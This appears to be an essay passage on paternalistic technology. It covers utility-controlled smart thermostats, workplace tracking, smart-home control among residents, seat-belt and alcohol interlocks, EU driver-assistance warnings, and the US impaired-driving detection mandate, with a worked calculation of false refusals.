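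Reactance depends on noticing a threat, so a hidden restriction might not provoke it at all. *Technology Paternalism and the Reactance Deficit*, a 2025 preprint, describes an online experiment on this in which 137 people had to buy a T-shirt in a web shop. One group shopped without any influence. An AI-based budget app nudged a second group, restricted a third in a way they could reverse, a fourth in a way they couldn't, and a fifth covertly.

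Participants described their reactions straight after shopping, and again after reading how AI can support decisions and how that support can become paternalistic. The researchers report evidence of a "reactance deficit", meaning that people may struggle to summon their natural resistance to highly paternalistic systems.

A lack of resistance to the covert restriction follows almost directly from Brehm's theory. The group that faced an open but irreversible restriction is a more interesting test. If its members saw the restriction and still didn't resist, they may not have understood what they had lost, or they may not have cared much about a T-shirt. They may also have thought that a budget app is supposed to stop people from spending, which is what someone who installs one to curb her own shopping wants.

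The word "deficit" implies that people ought to have resisted, which is true only if the restriction wronged them. The second round of answers doesn't settle whether it did, because the text participants had read about the paternalistic potential of AI both informed them and suggested what to object to. It is therefore hard to tell whether they reached their objections themselves or took them from the text. Each group also had only about 27 people, too few to detect small differences reliably.

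### Feeling in control of a fridge

If people can overlook a restriction, their answers to questions about control may be wrong. The psychologist Ellen Langer showed in the 1970s that people often believe they control things that depend on chance. Spiekermann cites this work as a reason to vary how much control people actually have, instead of only asking how much they feel they have.

The opposite mistake is also possible. A woman may agree that she can't overrule her thermostat because she has never found the setting that lets her. Her answer is a good reason to redesign the menu, but it isn't evidence that the thermostat can't be overruled.

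In Spiekermann's paper sample, 96 people read about a fridge that ordered food by itself, and 104 read about one that needed their approval first. The first group rated their control at 3.25 on average and the second at 3.26. Some participants may have missed the one sentence that differed between the descriptions. A manufacturer relying on these ratings could remove the approval step and conclude that its customers had lost no control.

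## Who is in control when nobody in the room is?

A fridge that orders food by itself has to follow somebody's rules about what to order. Those rules might come from its owner, the manufacturer, a supermarket that pays to supply it, or whichever family member set up the account. If the rest of the family dislikes what it orders, they need to know whose rules to change. People whose thermostat won't respond to its dial also need to know who controls it, because somebody elsewhere can usually make it respond.

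### The patrons

Spiekermann and Pallas named engineers, marketers and regulators as likely patrons, and all three might shape a seat-belt alarm. A regulator requires a warning, an engineer picks a sound that nobody can ignore, and a marketer asks for a softer one because the alarm puts off buyers.

These three groups do most of their work before the car reaches its owner, so the list suits devices whose rules don't change after they leave the factory. But a connected device can receive new rules at any time, and they may come from someone outside the three groups, such as an employer or an electricity company.

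Kinder and colleagues add users as a fourth group. In their project, for example, workers rejected a wrist-worn monitor in favour of one more like a mobile phone. That choice changed the monitor's shape but not the rules it applied or who received the results, so it hardly makes the workers patrons.

Patrons may also be protecting themselves, as an employer does when it wants to avoid paying compensation. One way to tell this from concern for the user is to ask whether the patron would keep the device even if it didn't benefit the user. If so, the user's benefit isn't why the patron keeps it, although the patron may sincerely welcome that benefit.

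### Two years at a road-maintenance company

Kinder and colleagues spent two years at the British road-maintenance firm, which they call company X. They interviewed managers, foremen, office staff and crews, and watched them work at depots and on the roads. Many conversations took place in vans or over tea. The researchers also sat in on meetings where managers and designers discussed which technology to introduce.

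The firm had several reasons to want more data. Traffic, heavy machinery, noise and vibration endangered its workers, and the law required it to protect them. Clients favoured bidders with a good safety record, and injured workers or motorists could sue. The firm also worked under complicated contracts and subcontracts, so it often had to prove who had done which job.

Safety rules shaped the work before any new device arrived. The crew that filled holes in the middle of a road without cones had first objected that the job needed two more men to divert the traffic. They also thought the bigger holes should go to a crew with a machine that reheats tarmac, which would avoid the vibration of a jackhammer. When they phoned the depot, a manager told them to "do the ones that need patching". One of the men said crews sometimes drove around for hours looking for damage they could repair safely,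 and that managers thought they were making it up.

The rules restricted these men, who disliked working in cumbersome protective gear, but also gave them an argument for refusing a job. A manager who suspects a crew of being lazy can't easily order them to ignore the firm's own posters.

Both sides used the same argument about a device the firm was planning for its road inspectors. The inspectors drove around looking for defects and recorded them on handheld computers. Managers wanted to add a button that inspectors would have to press at each defect to record its satellite position. The managers said this would help repair crews find the right hole and spend less time among moving traffic.

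One inspector, K., replied that the button would make his own work more dangerous. On a three-lane roundabout he would normally spot a defect from the van, memorise it and write it down once he had parked. His manager suggested standing on the kerb instead. K. also thought the managers were trying to control how he worked, and after years on these roads he saw no need for a device "to show me where I am". His technical doubts were reasonable too, because the system was accurate only to within ten metres, and a badly damaged road could have several holes in that distance.

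The firm had already fitted satellite tracking to some of its gritters, the lorries that spread salt and grit on icy roads, so that it could trace stolen vehicles and show clients where the lorries had been. When some drivers asked who would see the data, the manager in charge assured them that "there's no one sat there all day looking at this tracking data". The firm later used the data to discipline drivers for speeding. They doubted the figures because they had seen the trial system put lorries in the wrong place, but they dropped their objections when the manager explained how it calculated speed. After another driver had an accident, the records showed that he had kept to the speed limit, and many drivers' opinion of the system improved.

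An employee in a control room for high-speed roads told Kinder and colleagues that tracking "protects the guys as well". The firm said a new camera on one van was for monitoring traffic, but the van's crew were convinced it was there to watch them. The researchers found the claim of protection rather hollow, since the firm, not its drivers, was liable for damage, and managers had introduced the system without drivers asking for it.

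The firm would surely have kept the tracking even if it had never helped a driver, because it needed the records for its clients. So the tracking was mainly for the firm's benefit, and the cleared driver was lucky that his interests matched the firm's. The button is a less clear case. Managers may have wanted repair crews to spend less time on the road, but that would have been for the crews' benefit, while the inspectors bore the extra risk.

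### Were the workers subdued?

Spiekermann and Pallas feared that machines acting autonomously might subdue people. Kinder and colleagues concluded that the systems at company X were far less controlling than managers intended, because the systems made errors and workers could work around them or refuse to use them. The researchers thought the firm was already paternalistic and the technology made it more so.

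This is a good reason not to infer a device's effect on people from what its buyers hope it will do. But the inspectors hadn't yet received the button, so it was only a prediction that they would work around it. The gritter drivers already had their system, and some of them got into trouble because of it. More importantly, none of these devices prevented anyone from acting. They collected information and a manager decided what to do with it, so the drivers could at least argue with a person.

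*Sensor Networks or Smart Artifacts?* (Kortuem, Alford and colleagues, 2007), from the same research project, came closer to testing a machine that stops its user. It studied a road company it calls Safe-company, whose workers were at risk of vibration white finger. In this condition, years of using drills and similar tools make the fingers numb and white, and in advanced cases the damage is permanent.

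British rules limit a worker's daily exposure to vibration, averaged over eight hours. Employers must act when exposure reaches 2.5 metres per second squared, and it must not go above 5. Under the standard formula, doubling the vibration cuts the permitted time to a quarter. A drill that vibrates at 10 metres per second squared would reach the lower value after half an hour and the upper one after two hours.

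Workers were supposed to time themselves and record the times on a paper sheet, but they often filled it in from memory over lunch. This could be unreliable because the amount of drilling varied so much. In the observed pattern of work, a crew might fill 5 to 20 holes a day and drill two or three times at each, usually for one to five minutes, for a total of between ten minutes and five hours. Many workers also thought the danger didn't apply to them because they had done the job for twenty years without trouble.

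The researchers put vibration sensors on a drill and gave each worker a small meter that displayed his exposure so far. At the end of the day, the meter's data went to a database that managers could use for reports. In a two-week trial, the system estimated exposure with an error of less than 8%.

The prototype served both managers and workers to some extent, but the same sensors could have served either group alone. If the data went only to managers, they could check whether workers kept to the limits and punish those who didn't. If the results appeared only on the worker's display, he could decide when to put down the drill, but the firm would have no proof to show an auditor.

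Workers generally liked the meter and compared it to a mobile phone. A project manager thought they would object only if the firm linked it to their pay. But two weeks is a short time, and the gritter drivers had also been fairly relaxed before anyone used their data against them. At Safe-company, tracking units in vehicles had been damaged, possibly on purpose. The firm responded by hiding new units under the vehicles, where workers could no longer tell whether they were switched on.

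The researchers also considered a drill that would shut itself off when its user reached the limit. They didn't test it, but they found support among both workers and managers for an automatic shutoff and for a warning alone. One objection was that a job might need only another thirty seconds of drilling. Another was that workers would swap meters to keep the drill running. This would record one worker's exposure under another's name, so the shutoff could spoil the records meant to protect their hands.

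### When the electricity company adjusts the cooling

Electricity companies can limit how much people cool their own homes. On a very hot afternoon, so many air conditioners run at once that demand may exceed supply. A company can pay customers to let it raise their thermostat settings for a few hours, which the industry calls demand response.

In June 2021, Karen Rogers's family in Galveston, Texas, noticed that their house had become uncomfortably hot. KPRC 2's *Local residents say smart thermostats were controlled remotely* (2021) reports that Rogers found an activity log recording a "saving event" that the utility had started. Her thermostat was part of a scheme called Smart Savers Texas. CenterPoint, which runs the local power lines, couldn't by law offer such a scheme directly to households, so it notified another company, EnergyHub, which adjusted the thermostats. The adjustment on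 16 June lasted three hours and was one of two yearly tests.

The Fox News presenter Tucker Carlson told viewers that power companies were changing people's thermostats without their permission. Mulder (2021), in *Tucker Carlson distorts Texas' smart thermostat energy conservation programs*, rated the claim false. Customers had agreed, through an app, to changes of up to four degrees Fahrenheit (about two degrees Celsius) between two and ten times a summer. In return they entered a prize draw for $5,000 towards their energy bills. They could leave the scheme, or use the thermostat or the app to override any change.

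Mulder was right that people had given permission, but some clearly hadn't understood what they had permitted. One Houston family, whose thermostat had come with a home security package, "woke up sweating". Even the scheme's name depended on the brand of thermostat. According to the Fort Worth Star-Telegram, Nest owners knew it as Rush Hour Rewards and owners of some other brands as "Give Back, Get Back". Rogers opted out after looking into the scheme.

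Swift (2007), in *Locating 'Agency' Within Ubiquitous Computing Systems*, distinguishes software that supplants its user, by acting within limits she has set, from software that supersedes her, by acting without her knowledge. In Texas, the same signal supplanted customers who remembered the terms, since they had delegated the decision, and superseded those who didn't know about the scheme. Both groups had an override, but customers who didn't know about the scheme might have spent the afternoon looking for a fault in the air conditioner.

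### The day the override stopped working

Colorado customers had less control on 30 August 2022, when the utility Xcel Energy locked about 22,000 thermostats for several hours. Temperatures were above 90°F (32°C) and a power plant was out of action. Denver7's *Thousands of Xcel customers locked out of thermostats during 'energy emergency'* describes Tony Talarico trying to cool his partner's house and finding the setting fixed at 78 or 79°F (about 26°C), with a message giving an "energy emergency" as the reason. Some customers reported 88°F (31°C) indoors. According to KNSI (2022), some felt "dumb" for signing up.

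The customers had joined a scheme called AC Rewards for a $100 credit and $25 a year. An Xcel vice president pointed out that the scheme was voluntary, and said this was the first time in six years that customers couldn't override a change. Talarico replied that he hadn't known it was possible.

The terms did allow for it in at least one other state. In 2019 Xcel Energy sent a South Dakota regulator the wording it used in Minnesota, which let customers opt out of "most" events. A household would have had to infer from that one word that it could not opt out of some events. Xcel also said that it would track how often customers opted out and might remove those who abused the option. On a later enrolment page, Xcel promises that customers can "opt out of any event, any time", although its terms may differ between states.

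Because of the lock, Lisa Bledsoe thought her air conditioner had broken and paid $99 for a repair visit, Denver7 reported in a follow-up. The technician found nothing wrong, and the fee was almost as much as the joining credit.

If Xcel had allowed overrides and a quarter of the households had used them, the grid would have lost less than 5 of an estimated 19 megawatts in savings. This estimate applies the savings rate in San Antonio to Colorado's 22,000 thermostats. Mulder reports that 150,000 thermostats in San Antonio together save 128 megawatts, or about 0.85 kilowatts each. Reliant's *Increasing DR Through REPs* (2022), a presentation by a Texas electricity retailer, assumes a similar 1 kilowatt per thermostat.

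Xcel could answer that people are most likely to override on the hottest days, when demand most needs to fall, so the share who override might be far above a quarter. If the shortage had led to power cuts, households outside the scheme would have suffered too. Under Spiekermann and Pallas's rule about harm to others, that is a real argument for a lock, but it doesn't explain why a household with a sick person apparently had no way to override it. Exempting a few hundred such households would have reduced the power saved by well under one megawatt.

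Xcel locked the thermostats under a deal in which it paid customers to give up some control. That was an ordinary trade, not something done for the customers' own good, even though Xcel said the scheme "helps everybody". The fair complaint is that some customers hadn't understood what they were agreeing to give up.

### A limit without an opt-out

Germany handles a similar problem differently. Since January 2024, under rules from the Federal Network Agency, the national energy regulator, local grid operators may temporarily reduce the power of new heat pumps, car chargers, air conditioners and home batteries that draw more than 4.2 kilowatts. An operator may do this only when the local grid is at risk of overload, and generally has to leave each device at least 4.2 kilowatts. The rest of the household's supply is unaffected. In exchange, customers pay lower network charges, and the operator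 can't use a weak grid as a reason to refuse or delay connecting their device.

Suppose a car needs 22 kilowatt-hours. An 11-kilowatt charger would normally supply that in two hours, but at 4.2 kilowatts it would take a little over five. The delay makes no difference to someone who charges overnight, but it might matter to a nurse called in at short notice. Even at the lower power, the car would gain roughly 23 kilometres of range an hour if it uses 18 kilowatt-hours per 100 kilometres.

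Under the German rules, the household cannot override the operator and needn't have agreed to anything except buying the device. These rules are stricter than the Colorado scheme in that respect, but they protect people better against surprises because the regulator has set limits in advance on what the operator may do. Households with an energy management system also keep some choice. The operator gives them a single limit for all the controllable devices, so they can slow the car's charging and leave the heat pump running.

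Britain left people more choice. Under rules in force since 2022, new home chargers must offer off-peak charging as the default, but the owner can change the hours or override them for a particular charge. This relies on most people keeping the default. If too many drivers in one street override it on the same cold evening, the operator can't count on it to protect the local cable.

### The seller who never quite leaves

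A utility's request often reaches the device through the manufacturer. Under the Rush Hour Rewards agreement, the utility notifies Google, whose servers then change the temperature on the customer's Nest thermostat. The customer can override the change by turning the dial. But the manufacturer can also use its connection to the device to change or withdraw functions on its own initiative.

In April 2025 Google announced that it would end support for the first two generations of the Nest Learning Thermostat, sold from 2011. That October it disconnected them from its app. Owners could no longer adjust the heating from their phones or by voice, though they could still set the temperature and schedule on the thermostat itself. The people Yang and Newman interviewed about their Nests in 2013 would have owned these models.

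Most owners could still use the dial, so they kept the control they needed. But an owner who couldn't walk to the hall and had relied on voice commands lost her only practical override. Google's reason was that the old hardware was hard to keep updating. That may well be true, and an old connected device without security updates can endanger its owner. But if Google had only wanted to protect her, it could have let her decide whether to accept the risk. The change also saved Google the cost of supporting old products.

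A company can also start charging for functions that buyers thought they already owned. The Norwegian smart-home firm Futurehome went bankrupt in May 2025, and the business that took over its platform soon introduced a subscription of about 1,200 kroner ($117) a year. Customers who didn't pay lost the app and the automations they had set up. The new owner gave an openly commercial reason, that it needed the money to keep the service running. Without any income, the servers might have closed for everyone. But people who had already paid for the hub had to choose between paying again and losing most of what it did.

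Updates can remove a choice more quietly. Until March 2025, owners of certain Amazon Echo speakers in the United States could set the speaker to process their voice commands at home and send no recordings to Amazon. Amazon withdrew the option as it prepared to introduce Alexa+, even for owners who did not want the new AI features. It explained that these features depended on its own servers.

None of these three changes was really paternalistic, because the companies were mainly looking after their products and finances. A compulsory security update is closer to paternalism, since it protects the owner whether she wants it or not. It also protects other people. In 2016 the Mirai malware took over hundreds of thousands of cameras, routers and other devices, many of which still had their factory passwords, and its operators used them to knock major websites offline. An owner who refuses to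 secure her camera may harm somebody else, so Spiekermann and Pallas's rule would allow the manufacturer to require the update. The manufacturer still could not use that update to remove a function she likes merely because it wants to stop paying for it.

### One account, several residents

At home, the patron may be another resident. For *Who's In Control?* (2019), Christine Geeng and Franziska Roesner interviewed 18 people who lived in smart homes with others, and also asked them short questions during their daily lives. The person who installed the devices had an outsized role in choosing, controlling and fixing them. Parents and children negotiated over what the children could use.

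Kinder and colleagues' fourth group fits much better here than it did at company X. The installer is a user, but he also writes the rules that the devices apply to everyone else. Often nobody plans this. His partner sees no reason to install the app until he is away for a week and the lamps come on at five in the morning.

Even the old controls may work less well than before. A smart bulb needs constant power to receive commands, so turning it off at the wall also disconnects it from the app. The installer may respond by taping over the switch. His lighting schedule then works, but a visitor who wants to turn off the light has to ask him.

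Geeng and Roesner found few worries about privacy among the people living together, but warned that this might reflect whom they had interviewed, mostly people who had brought the devices home themselves. A study made up mainly of installers can show how much they do for a household, but is likely to miss some of what the other members put up with.

Many of these arrangements are well meant. If a man programmes the hall light so that his wife won't trip at night, and she likes it, there is nothing to object to. If she has asked him to stop and he keeps the light on for her safety, he is being paternalistic in the ordinary sense, and the lamp is only his means of doing so. If he uses the hall sensor's log to check when she came home, he is watching her, though he may still say it is for her safety.

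Some people use the same functions to frighten a partner. For the New York Times article *Thermostats, Locks and Lights* (2018), Nellie Bowles interviewed more than 30 people, including victims of domestic abuse, their lawyers and shelter workers. One woman had turned on her air conditioner, but it then switched off without her touching it. Another found that the code to her front door changed every day. That year, a British court jailed a man who had eavesdropped on his estranged wife through the tablet that controlled the heating and lights in the home they had shared.

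The abuser usually needs no technical skill. Diana Freed, Jackeline Palmer and colleagues spoke to 89 people, including survivors and professionals who help them, for *"A Stalker's Paradise"* (2018). The study covers phones and online accounts far more than household devices. It found that many abusers used ordinary screens and menus, often with a password they already had. The software treats such a person as an authorised user. Better protection against hackers therefore does little for the victim, and it can even help keep her out of an account in the abuser's name.

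These interviews show that such abuse happens and how it works, but not how common it is. They also complicate the demand for an override, because if the right to overrule a device belongs to the account holder, the abuser has another way to undo whatever his partner does. It would help her more if the control in the room took priority over the app for a few hours, so that she could turn up the heating and he couldn't turn it down from work.

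That is an easy fix for a thermostat, where a mistake by a guest or a child would rarely do much harm. It is harder for a front door. The woman whose code has changed may be standing outside, and the manufacturer can't give a new code to everyone who calls and claims to live there. If it asks for proof, it will probably ask for the name on the account.

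## May a car refuse its driver, with no way to overrule it?

A driver whose car won't start is much like someone locked out of her own home, except that the law may require the lock. Regulators have used cars to restrain drivers since the early 1970s, with measures ranging from a short chime to a refusal to start. Cars therefore provide the longest record of how people respond to machines designed to stop them.

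### The belt interlock of 1974

In the early 1970s most Americans didn't wear seat belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, first accepted a buzzer and flashing light that came on for at least a minute if anyone in front was unbelted. The Transportation Research Board's *Buckling Up* (2004) recounts that drivers silenced the buzzer by fastening the belt once and tucking it behind the seat, or by knotting it so it couldn't retract.

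NHTSA then required an interlock that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had fastened their belts. From August 1973, the rule applied to new cars without airbags or other automatic protection. People had to sit down before buckling up, so leaving a belt fastened behind the seat no longer worked. Many models had an emergency button under the bonnet that allowed a single start. This helped a driver with a faulty sensor, but few people would open the bonnet every morning to avoid wearing a belt.

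At first the interlock worked well. Observers at 138 sites in six urban areas found 59% of drivers wearing belts in 1974 cars with the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 cars with the buzzer and light. But *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Occupant Crash Protection*, a 2013 Federal Register notice by NHTSA, describes a field study in which belt use in 1974 cars fell from 64% in February to 41% in November. The study attributed the fall to mechanical trouble and to drivers learning to bypass the interlock. Only 54% of the owners interviewed said they had never bypassed it.

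Many drivers who had no convenient override made their own, which was worse for safety than an official one. Pressing a button to move the car across the drive would bypass the interlock only once, whereas cutting a wire left it disabled, so it could no longer remind drivers who simply forgot their belts.

Of the owners interviewed, 59% viewed the interlock unfavourably, as did 87% of those who didn't wear belts. The law professor Jerry Mashaw says Congress received more letters complaining about it than about the "Saturday Night Massacre", President Nixon's dismissal of the prosecutor investigating him. In October 1974, about fourteen months after the rule took effect, Congress prohibited NHTSA from requiring an interlock, or a buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. Carmakers could still fit interlocks voluntarily but had little reason to.

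Congress replaced a device that people couldn't ignore with a light and chime that lasted four to eight seconds. Drivers ignored the new reminder almost completely. In a study of rental cars at Phoenix airport, 13.1% of drivers with the reminder wore lap and shoulder belts, compared with 12.8% of drivers without one.

Even before the interlock became compulsory, there was some evidence for persistent reminders as a compromise. The one study NHTSA had funded, also on rental cars, found that drivers wore belts on 56% of trips with the interlock, about 50% with persistent reminders and 23% with neither. The difference between the interlock and the reminders wasn't statistically significant. However, rental customers rarely tamper with a car they will soon return, and a third of the drivers in each group said they would disconnect the system in their own car.

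Belt use eventually rose under a rule that people could break. New York passed the first state law requiring seat belts in 1984, and Marist Poll's *Time Machine* reports that belt use among drivers rose from 11% in 1980 to 49% in 1990, largely as such laws and their fines spread. In 2025 it was 91.3% among adults in front seats. These figures show that a country can get nearly everyone to buckle up without an interlock. They don't prove that fines work better than interlocks, because the laws had decades to take effect while the interlock had little more than a year, and belts also became more comfortable.

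A milder interlock might have survived. NHTSA later tested a device that stopped unbelted drivers from shifting into gear for up to eight seconds. Belt use among commercial drivers rose by 20 percentage points, although they could still drive unbelted if they waited. The form of the lock also affects how people feel about it. A gearshift interlock lets an unbelted driver start the engine, which an ignition interlock prevents. The Day's *Seat belt interlocks can increase restraint use, IIHS finds* reports that about 80% of participants in a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found a gearshift interlock acceptable, but only 32% favoured one on the ignition.

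In 2012 Congress let NHTSA accept seat-belt interlocks again as one way of meeting its safety standard, though the agency still cannot require them. BMW soon asked to install one instead of passing the crash test with unbelted dummies. It preferred a version that would let an unbelted driver go slowly, for instance to a mailbox. NHTSA refused, partly because it didn't want to remove protection from people who would still end up unbelted. That concern was reasonable after 1974. A carmaker that assumes its interlock will always work may leave out padding that someone needs when the interlock fails.

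### A lock for convicted drivers

Alcohol interlocks have lasted much longer. Courts and licensing authorities impose them on people who have driven drunk. Like Saab's Alcokey, they test the driver's breath before the engine will start. The usual limit is 0.02 grams per decilitre, according to *Maryland Ignition Interlock License Restriction*, an assessment by Blueprints, a register of crime-prevention programmes. That is a quarter of the level at which US traffic statistics count a driver as alcohol-impaired.

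After the engine has started, the device requires another breath sample every 10 to 15 minutes and gives the driver several minutes to pull over somewhere safe. The repeated tests make it harder for a drunk driver to get around the device by having a sober friend blow into it before he leaves. A driver who fails the first test can't overrule the result and has to wait until he is sober or travel some other way.

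Two randomised trials in Maryland provide unusually good evidence. Both assigned drivers with several alcohol offences, who were about to get their licences back, to either an interlock programme or ordinary probation. In the first trial, with 1,387 drivers and a one-year restriction, 2.4% of the interlock group committed another alcohol-related traffic violation that year, compared with 6.7% of the probation group.

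The results can't be attributed entirely to the lock, because only about 57% of the interlock group installed the device at the outset. Another 23% declared that they owned no car and wouldn't drive one without an interlock, and 14% didn't comply and remained suspended. The trial therefore measured the whole programme, including its effect on people who were not supposed to drive at all.

In the year after the restriction ended, the two groups no longer differed significantly. Over the full two years, 5.9% of the interlock group and 9.1% of the others had a new violation, which implies that about 3.5% and 2.4% had their first in the second year. That difference could easily be chance, but it provides no evidence that a year with the interlock taught drivers to restrain themselves.

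The second trial kept 1,927 drivers in their programmes for two years. The interlock group's reoffending rate was 36% lower than the others' during that time and 32% lower in the following two years. Such a lasting benefit is an exception in the research. Willis, Lybrand and Bellamy (2004), in *Alcohol ignition interlock programmes for reducing drink driving recidivism*, reviewed the earlier studies and found no evidence of a benefit after removal. *Enhancing the Use of Vehicle Alcohol Interlocks With Emerging Technology* cites two meta-analyses which found that interlocks reduced reoffending by about 64% while installed, and says that all evaluations but one found that the benefit ended when the device was removed. Two years may be long enough to form a habit, but one trial isn't enough evidence to be sure.

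Offenders don't like the interlock. Only 10% to 20% choose it over a short suspension, even though it would let them drive. Some may expect to drive while suspended, with nothing in the car to stop them. More accept the interlock when the alternative is house arrest with electronic monitoring.

States seem to benefit when they require the interlock widely. *Motor Vehicle Safety*, a review of technology and legislation, reports 26% fewer drunk drivers in fatal crashes in states that require it after any drink-driving conviction than in states with no such law. States that pass strict laws may also police the roads more strictly, so the interlock may not account for all of the difference.

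Dutch courts ended the country's alcohol interlock programme because, according to Blom and Weijters (2024) in *Short-Term Effectiveness of an Alcohol Ignition Interlock Programme*, it punished people a second time for the same offence and the licensing authority couldn't take account of differences between drivers. As a result, the programme was much harder on some drivers than on others. For example, a farm worker who lived 15 kilometres from the nearest bus stop would have had the same device as a clerk who lived above a railway station, though only the farm worker would have needed a car to keep his job.

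### Warnings that come back at every start

The European Union has chosen systems that are much easier to overrule. Since July 2024, it has required every new car to have intelligent speed assistance, which uses cameras and maps to work out the speed limit and warns the driver when she exceeds it. Most cars beep, and a few push the accelerator back against her foot. Since July 2026, it has also required new cars to have a distraction warning, which tracks the driver's head and face and sounds an alarm when she looks away for too long.

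According to AutoWeek's *Vanaf dit jaar houden nieuwe auto’s je verplicht in de gaten*, both systems are on whenever the car starts. The driver can switch off the distraction warning, but has to do it again on every trip. Auto24's *Радикальные изменения от ЕС* confirms that this was still true in November 2026. If switching it off takes five seconds, a driver who makes 700 trips a year will spend nearly an hour a year doing so.

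The reset might help a driver who turned off the warning in a temper last month and is tired tonight. But it is a heavy burden when a car often warns without good reason, and AutoWeek's testers found many that did. Some cars beeped when the testers glanced at the navigation screen or looked over their shoulder, as drivers do to avoid a crash. The speed warning starts when the speedometer shows 1 km/h over the limit, and speedometers generally read high. If one reads 3 km/h too high, the warning will sound at a true speed of 98 km/h in a 100 km/h zone.

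The evidence that speed assistance helps is thinner than the evidence for either interlock. According to AutoWeek, the EU says tests show that people drive more slowly with it. That is plausible, but the EU required the system, and a warning can only slow down people who leave it on. Dagens PS's *För mycket "pling och plong" i nya bilar* describes a survey of 4,553 German drivers in which just over a quarter switched off speed assistance. Of these, 79% gave the warning sounds as a reason, or about a fifth of all the drivers surveyed.

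More than eight in ten were nevertheless satisfied with driver assistance overall, so they were not simply against being helped. *Cette décision devrait mettre fin aux horribles bips des nouvelles voitures* (Sabbadini, 2026) describes cars that beep for reasons their drivers can no longer identify. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, spent 2026 collecting data on false warnings and unwanted interventions. It wants these to count in its ratings from 2029, which would give carmakers a commercial reason to fix them.

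The EU may also move in the opposite direction. The Leader's *EU to take control of your speed by 2030* (July 2026) reported that the European Commission was examining technology that would slow a speeding car automatically. According to Aladro's *La Unión Europea diseña un sistema para que los coches limiten la aceleración* (2026), the car would ignore ordinary pressure on the accelerator above the limit, but the driver could still floor the pedal to get full power in an emergency, such as an overtaking manoeuvre gone wrong. Both articles are press reports of a plan that has not been adopted as law. Aladro also claims that most drivers disconnect the present warning, a far higher share than the German survey found.

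Flooring the accelerator would be a good override in an emergency, because a frightened driver could do it without searching a menu. It would be much less useful against routine mistakes. Suppose a car is on a motorway and its camera picks up a sign for 50 on the exit road alongside. The car loses power among lorries doing 90, and the driver has to floor the pedal on an ordinary stretch of road. Even in Spiekermann's questionnaire, where nobody's car slowed down, people felt less in control of a system that braked than of one that recommended braking.

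### A test for everyone

The United States has ordered a stricter measure that covers even drivers who have done nothing wrong. Section 24220 of the 2021 infrastructure act directs NHTSA to require technology in new passenger cars that detects an impaired driver and can "prevent or limit motor vehicle operation". NHTSA's *Advanced Impaired Driving Prevention Technology* (2026) explains that the car may monitor how the person drives, measure blood alcohol, or do both. The technology has to work passively, which NHTSA takes to mean without any direct action by the people in the car. Drivers would not have to blow into a tube, and many would not notice the test unless they failed it.

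The case for the law is the number of deaths from drunk driving. In 2023, 12,429 people died in US crashes involving a driver with a blood alcohol level of 0.08 grams per decilitre or higher, about 30% of all road deaths. The Independent's *Federal law would stop the cars of drunk or impaired drivers* describes the family the measure is named after. Rana Abbas Taylor lost her sister, brother-in-law, nephew and two nieces in January 2019, when a driver at almost four times the limit hit their car on the way home from a holiday.

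The act gave NHTSA until November 2024 to issue the rule, with an extension of up to three years. In February 2026 the agency told Congress that no technology on the market could detect alcohol impairment both accurately and passively. It had still not proposed a rule by 24 October 2026, according to The Blaze's *KILL-SWITCH UPDATE* (2026), a column in a conservative outlet that opposes the mandate. Claims that all new cars will have a "kill switch" in 2027 are therefore wrong, as Consumer Reports' *No, Your Car Isn’t Getting a 'Kill Switch' in 2027* said in July.

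The term "kill switch" is also misleading because it suggests that an official could stop a car from an office. Nothing in section 24220 requires that, and the decision would be made in the car. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman from Kentucky, tried to remove the measure's funding in early 2026 and lost by 268 votes to 164. In The Blaze's *Republicans speak out against 'kill switch' mandate for all new cars* (2026), he raises a better objection, asking how a driver could appeal the car's decision and whether she would press a button on the dashboard or "start talking to an AI". He imagines a mother who swerves in a snowstorm to avoid a neighbour's pet, and whose car classifies her as drunk and deactivates itself.

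Congress left NHTSA some room to answer him. A car that limits a suspect driver to a low speed would meet the requirement to "prevent or limit" driving, as would one that won't move. The agency also recognises that a moving car is a harder problem than a parked one, because stopping it in its lane could cause the crash the system is meant to prevent.

### Why most refusals could be mistakes

As with the Alcokey, most of the drivers tested would be sober, so wrong refusals could outnumber correct ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 of every million starts are by impaired drivers, and that the device catches 95% of them and wrongly refuses 0.5% of the sober drivers.

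The device will then stop 950 of the 1,000 impaired drivers and miss 50. It will also stop 0.5% of the 999,000 sober drivers, or 4,995 people, so about 84% of its 5,945 refusals will be mistaken. A sober commuter who starts her car twice a day can expect three or four refusals a year, and after the second she will probably assume the device is broken.

Real impairment may be even rarer. NHTSA's report cites estimates of 227 billion driving trips and 127 million episodes of alcohol-impaired driving a year. The estimates come from different years and sources, but together they suggest about 560 impaired trips per million. At that rate, about 90% of the same device's refusals would be mistaken.

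NHTSA says that even 99.9% accuracy could produce "millions to tens of millions" of errors a year, counting both sober drivers refused and drunk ones let through. At 227 billion trips a year, a 0.1% error rate would produce more than that, about 227 million. Carmakers also gave a low figure when they warned that one false alarm in 10,000 trips could stop thousands of sober drivers a day. The same number of trips would produce about 62,000 false alarms a day.

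The lock is easier to defend for convicted drivers because each refusal is much more likely to be right. The people in the first Maryland trial had an average of about 3.6 earlier alcohol violations. If 5% of their starts were impaired, a device with the same error rates would stop 47,500 impaired and 4,750 sober starts per million, so only 9% of its refusals would be mistaken.

Suppose the car for everyone has an emergency override. A refused driver can press a button and drive, but only slowly and with the hazard lights flashing, and the car keeps a record. Most sober drivers who need to get somewhere will use it, and so will some drunk ones. The table shows two guesses about how many, along with a different remedy that lets a refused driver take a second test of the same accuracy.

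| Per million starts | Impaired drivers stopped | Sober drivers stopped | Refusals that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|
| No override | 950 | 4,995 | 84% |
| Override used by 90% of refused sober drivers and 20% of refused impaired ones | 760 | 500 | 40% |
| Override used by 90% of refused sober drivers and 60% of refused impaired ones | 380 | 500 | 57% |
| Second test instead of an override | 903 | 25 | 3% |

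In the second row, the override lets 4,495 sober drivers continue and puts 190 impaired ones back on the road, or about 24 sober drivers for each impaired one. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the impaired drivers are. Dividing NHTSA's 127 million episodes by its 12,429 deaths gives roughly one death per 10,000 impaired trips. The override would therefore lead to one death for about every 240,000 sober drivers it lets continue.

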